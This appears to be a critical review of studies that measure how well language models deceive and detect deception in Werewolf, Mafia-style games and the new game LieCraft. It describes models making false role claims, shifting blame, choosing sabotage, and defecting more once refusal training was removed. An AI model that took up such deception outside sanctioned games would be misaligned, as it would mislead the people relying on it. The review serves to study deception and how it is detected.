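*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by asking the players about each statement. Its games have eight players: four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, changed the subject or invented something. Every other player privately judges the same statement and rates its suspicion of the speaker from 0 to 1. A running suspicion score combines the newest rating, weighted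 at 70%, with the previous score, weighted at 30%.

This method could catch a werewolf who misleads with a true statement, which a fact-check would miss. But it depends on how well a model reports its own intentions, and Agarwal and colleagues do not name the model or models they used.

The paper's figures also conflict. Its summary reports 7,320 statements from 100 games, with werewolves deceptive in 31% of their turns. The results section reports 324 statements, 69% of which the speakers labelled deceptive, and a breakdown by type of deception covers 710 statements, 40% of them deceptive. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from ten games, not 100.

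Werewolves called 56 of their own 74 statements deceptive (76%), and villagers called 107 of their own 150 deceptive (71%), even though villagers have no secret role to hide. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving something out. Because the label covers such ordinary caution, it is a poor measure of lying.

The listeners' results look better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues report a precision of 71% to 73%, which means that speakers had admitted deception in about 72% of the cases where a listener suspected it. But speakers had admitted deception in 72% of *all* the judged cases, so a listener who picked statements at random would have done as well. The published counts show that listeners flagged 57% of the statements whose speakers admitted deception and 44% of the rest. That is a small difference. (The same counts give an overall accuracy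 of 57%, although the paper reports 52%.)

Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%, which suggests that listeners learn from a longer game. However, in a separate table of suspicion at the end of the game, villagers' suspicion of werewolves was only 46%, below their suspicion of the seer (54%) and the doctor (52%).

Suspicion of the seer averaged 57% before it revealed information and 49% afterwards, so speaking up seems to have helped real seers. Agarwal and colleagues do not report whether it also helped false ones. Listeners flagged 58% of omissions, 40% of inventions and 51% of statements that speakers called truthful, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that listeners miss omissions and catch inventions. With only 28 inventions, this comparison is weak evidence either way.

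### A villager between a detective and a mafioso

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) avoid the labelling problem by shrinking the game until one decision settles it. Their version, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then talk for two rounds, in random order and with at most 200 characters per message, and vote. The detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies the role, and the remaining villager has to choose between them.

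A single win rate would combine three skills: how well the mafioso deceives, how well the detective discloses its information, and how well the villager detects the lie. Costa and Vicente separate them by changing the model in one seat while keeping the other two fixed. They tested ten models in 140 combinations, with 100 games per combination, for a total of 14,000 games.

The table gives each model's win rate over 500 games in each role. The other two players in each game were copies of a single model, and each model faced the same five pairs.

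| Model | As the mafioso | As the villager | As the detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
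| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |

A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective but no better than the small open models as a villager. Claude Sonnet 4 lied almost as well as Claude Opus 4.1 but did little better than a coin toss when it had to spot a lie. (Costa and Vicente give villager accuracies of 85.7% for Grok 3 Mini and 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, apparently from a different selection of games.)

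Much of a detective's success came from saying what it knew. GPT-5 Mini announced its finding in the first round in 99.8% of its games. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed that it was the detective, so the villager had no claim from it to believe.

The whole tournament fits one formula:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of its odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The mafioso's deception is *m*, the detective's disclosure is *d*, and the villager's detection is *v*. Costa and Vicente assume that the villager guesses if the mafioso and the detective are equally persuasive or if the villager has no ability to tell them apart. Multiplying *v* by the difference between *m* and *d* is the simplest way to satisfy both conditions.

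Costa and Vicente tested the formula by leaving out a fifth of the combinations at a time and predicting their results from the rest. The typical error was about 9 percentage points. The mean squared error was 77% lower than that of a constant guess. They describe the guess as 50%, but their raw win counts fit a guess of 35%, the mafioso's average win rate, which is harder to beat. In every combination, at least two of the three players were the same model, so nobody has tested the formula on three different models.

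The formula also shows that a villager with a high *v* follows whoever makes the better case, which is not quite the same as finding the truth. If the detective is more persuasive than the mafioso by one unit, a villager with *v* = 2 loses only 12% of the time, compared with 38% for a villager with *v* = 0.5. If the mafioso is more persuasive by one unit, those figures rise to 88% and 62%. The data show this too. With Grok 3 Mini in all three seats, the villager's side won 92 of 100 games, but it won 28 when Llama 3.1 8B took over as the detective.

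In one printed game, Alice, the mafioso, won over Diana, a villager, with a false role claim. Bob, the detective, announced that Alice was the mafioso. Alice replied that *she* was the detective and had found Diana to be a villager. Diana reasoned that Alice's "investigation of me checks out" and declared her vote against Bob. But a mafioso in a three-player endgame already knows that the other two are innocent, so Alice could clear Diana without investigating anyone.

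Speaking last also helped. Mafiosi won 41% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35% overall, and detectives won 72%, compared with 65% overall. What looks like skill in a single game may therefore be partly due to a lucky turn order.

A villager also had more reason for doubt than the design suggests, because the prompt that Costa and Vicente print describes ordinary Mafia and does not mention the fixed night. As far as the villager could tell, the real detective might have died and the mafioso might be claiming the empty role. The rankings also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced the long instructions with 12 words, the models' deception scores correlated only moderately with the originals (about 0.5).

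### Telling werewolves from villagers by one statement

Cui and colleagues tested whether a model can recognise a werewolf from a single statement with no context, whereas a villager in Mini-Mafia can compare two stories. The statements came from 150 Chinese games with 12 players, in which 12 models took part. Besides ordinary werewolves and villagers, these games have special roles on both sides, such as a seer, a witch and a "wolf king" who can shoot another player when dying. Players with special roles have different things to talk about, so the researchers compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers.

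Each of five models judged 240 statements by werewolves and 240 by villagers, one at a time, with two labelled examples from each side. They guessed the speaker's side correctly in 60.8% to 70.2% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

This shows that werewolves talk differently from villagers, but not that the judges can recognise a lie, because nobody checked whether any of the statements was true. Werewolves know their partners and want different players voted out, which would affect what they talk about even if every sentence were accurate.

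A simple classifier that looked only at short strings of characters separated the werewolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. It also separated ordinary villagers from players with special roles on their own side, with 89.8% accuracy. Neither group in the second comparison had a secret allegiance to hide, so a classifier can score this well by picking up on the duties of each role.

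The largest difference in vocabulary was just as fragile. Werewolves scored higher on a list of words for strong emotion, but the difference disappeared without the word *tai* ("too"). One werewolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is a judgement about evidence rather than an outburst.

Three human raters, who scored 392 statements without seeing the speakers' roles, found more robust differences. They gave werewolves higher scores for emotional emphasis, excessive self-defence, talk about themselves and efforts to appear trustworthy. The largest gap, for excessive self-defence, was 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Honest players also defend themselves when accused, so a villager who relied on this sign would sometimes vote out the wrong person.

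Cui and colleagues then had six models write new statements for 200 speaking turns by villagers. Given the same public conversation, the models used more words of certainty when told they were werewolves posing as villagers than when told they were villagers. The instruction changed both the role and the purpose of the speech, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

In a preliminary result, a classifier distinguished werewolves' statements containing seer-related words from real seers' statements with 92.6% accuracy. This would be very useful to a villager if it held up, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The researchers selected the werewolves' statements by keyword, so some may have discussed another player's seer claim without making one. Each game also had four players on the werewolves' side and only one seer. If the werewolves' statements greatly outnumbered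 the seers', the classifier could score well by nearly always answering "werewolf".

Cues may not carry over between models either. In another check, classifiers trained on one model's statements scored 95.9% on those same statements but 52.7% on other models' statements.

### The Foaster and Kaggle rankings

Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, ranked seven models in an undated report on six-player games. Each game had two werewolves, a seer, a witch and two ordinary villagers. One model played both werewolves and another played the other four roles. Each pair of models played ten games, with each model playing the werewolves in five. GPT-5 came first and GPT-OSS last. All seven models date from 2025, and Foaster has since added others, such as Grok 4 Fast.

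Foaster measures manipulation by how often the village votes out one of its own when a given model plays the werewolves. On the first day, this happened in about 93% of games with GPT-5, 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53% with Kimi K2 and 14% with GPT-OSS. On the second day, the rate stayed at 93% for GPT-5 but fell to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for Kimi K2.

Random voting gives a baseline for these figures. If the werewolves have killed someone in the night, two of the five remaining players are werewolves, and a random vote removes an innocent player 60% of the time. If the witch has saved the victim, six players remain and the figure is 67%. Only GPT-5, playing as the werewolves, clearly beat these rates on the first day. Against most of the other models, the village found a werewolf more often than random voting would have. Each model played about 30 games as the werewolves, so GPT-5's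 lead is large enough to take seriously, but many of the smaller gaps are not.

Foaster's logs also contain false role claims that worked. In one game, the real seer correctly accused a werewolf played by Grok 4. The werewolf claimed to be the seer and accused her in return, his partner backed him, and the last undecided villager voted with them. A village can also lose by doubting an honest claim. In another game, the werewolves didn't need a false claim, because the villagers, all played by GPT-OSS, voted out the seer after she correctly named a werewolf. They objected that there was "no concrete proof yet".

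A third game shows a better way to handle a false claim. A werewolf claimed to be the witch. The real witch, played by Qwen3, knew from her own role that he was lying, so she did not have to judge how sincere he sounded. She kept quiet, let the village vote out the other werewolf, and poisoned the impostor that night.

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle also run the Game Arena, a public ranking that added Werewolf alongside chess and poker. An undated news item in The Decoder, *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top in every game. These rankings, which may have changed since, are weak evidence about deception because the item gives no win rates or numbers of games and does not separate lying from detecting lies, and because Google helps run the platform on which its models lead.

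All of these benchmarks test general-purpose models. Earlier systems, such as Deep Wolf in 2023, were often trained specifically for the game, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do without such training.

### Deception outside party games

Models may play Werewolf well because they have read about it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a new game and retells it in ten settings, including a hospital, an insurance company and a bank in a financial crisis. Five players play three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who earns points by helping, or a defector, who earns a bonus for sabotage. The players see which cards were played but not who played them, and at the end the cooperators can accuse someone.

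Because players choose their roles, the game measures willingness to deceive as well as skill. The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20%. Every model sometimes chose to defect. This choice may not reveal much about a model's ethics, because the rules allow it and the researchers set the points to make both roles attractive.

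Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the most successful model when it defected, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at accusing the right player. Across the 12 models, those that accused more accurately also tended to sabotage more successfully, and Olson and colleagues conclude that the two skills develop together. The pattern is suggestive, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected in only about one mission in twenty and could choose when to do so, whereas a player assigned the werewolf role has to deceive.

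The study also shows why counting false statements is a poor way to measure deception. GPT-4o sorted the defectors' successful deceptive statements into outright falsehoods, omissions, attempts to influence others, and shifting the blame. Ten of the 12 models had no outright falsehoods, and the highest share was 9%. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's deceptive statements shifted the blame, and nearly all the rest tried to influence the others. A program that checked each sentence against the facts would have missed most of this deception. Olson and colleagues write that all the models "outright lie", but their table does not support this.

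They also tested open models after removing their tendency to refuse requests. Some of these, especially the Gemma and DeepSeek versions, were more willing to deceive and defected much more often, but they were worse at winning.

### Does lying outrun detection?

Agarwal and colleagues started from the hypothesis that models learn to deceive faster than they learn to detect deception. In their games, the werewolves won 70% of the time and the villagers 10%, and the rest had no winner. This result seems to support the hypothesis, though werewolves can also win most games without telling any good lies if the rules favour them.

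A simple baseline is how often the deceivers would win if the honest players could not detect lies at all. In the five-player AIWolf game, if each vote removed a random player, the village would remove the werewolf on Day 1 one time in five, and otherwise on Day 2 one time in three, so the werewolf's side would win 53% of games. The same calculation for the eight-player game in *WOLF*, leaving out the doctor, gives the werewolves 77%. In Mini-Mafia, a villager who tosses a coin to choose between the other two players loses half the time.

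| Game | Liars' expected wins if the village guesses | Liars' actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| AIWolf 2025, five players | 53% | 41% of 120 games |
| *WOLF*, eight players | 77% | 70%, with 20% undecided |
| Mini-Mafia | 50% | 35% of 14,000 games |

In the AIWolf contest and in Mini-Mafia, the honest side did better than guessing. In *WOLF* the villagers did worse, winning 10% of games when guessing would have won 23%. If the 10% comes from only ten games, though, it is a single win.

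The fairest way to compare lying with lie detection is to have the same model do both. When one model played all three roles in Mini-Mafia, the mafioso won 8% of games with Grok 3 Mini, 30% with DeepSeek V3.1, 35% with GPT-5 Mini, 37% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 54% with Mistral 7B. The mafioso won more than half the games only with Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models tested. The villagers had a lot of help, because a living detective always knew who the mafioso was. In the five-player AIWolf game, by contrast, the seer may not have checked the werewolf, and a second liar may support the first.

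Opponents matter at least as much as the rules. As the mafioso, DeepSeek V3.1 won 58 of 100 games against two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini and 20 of 100 against two copies of Grok 3 Mini. Testing it against only one of these pairs would have made it look like either a strong liar or a weak one. GPT-5's 93% in the Foaster games likewise came only against villages played by other models.

The evidence also doesn't show that lying improves faster than lie detection as models get stronger. In Mini-Mafia, the three small open models won 20% to 27% of games as the mafioso and 56% to 58% as the villager. Claude Sonnet 4 was better than these models only at lying, while Grok 3 Mini's advantage over them was larger as a villager than as a liar. In *LieCraft*, lying and lie detection improved together.

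Little of this evidence covers the newest models. The models named in the Mini-Mafia and *LieCraft* tests date from 2025 or earlier. The Clocktower ranking includes GPT-6 Astra but does not rank lying and lie detection separately. Testing each new model as a werewolf against a fixed set of villagers, and as a villager against a fixed set of werewolves, would show which skill had improved.
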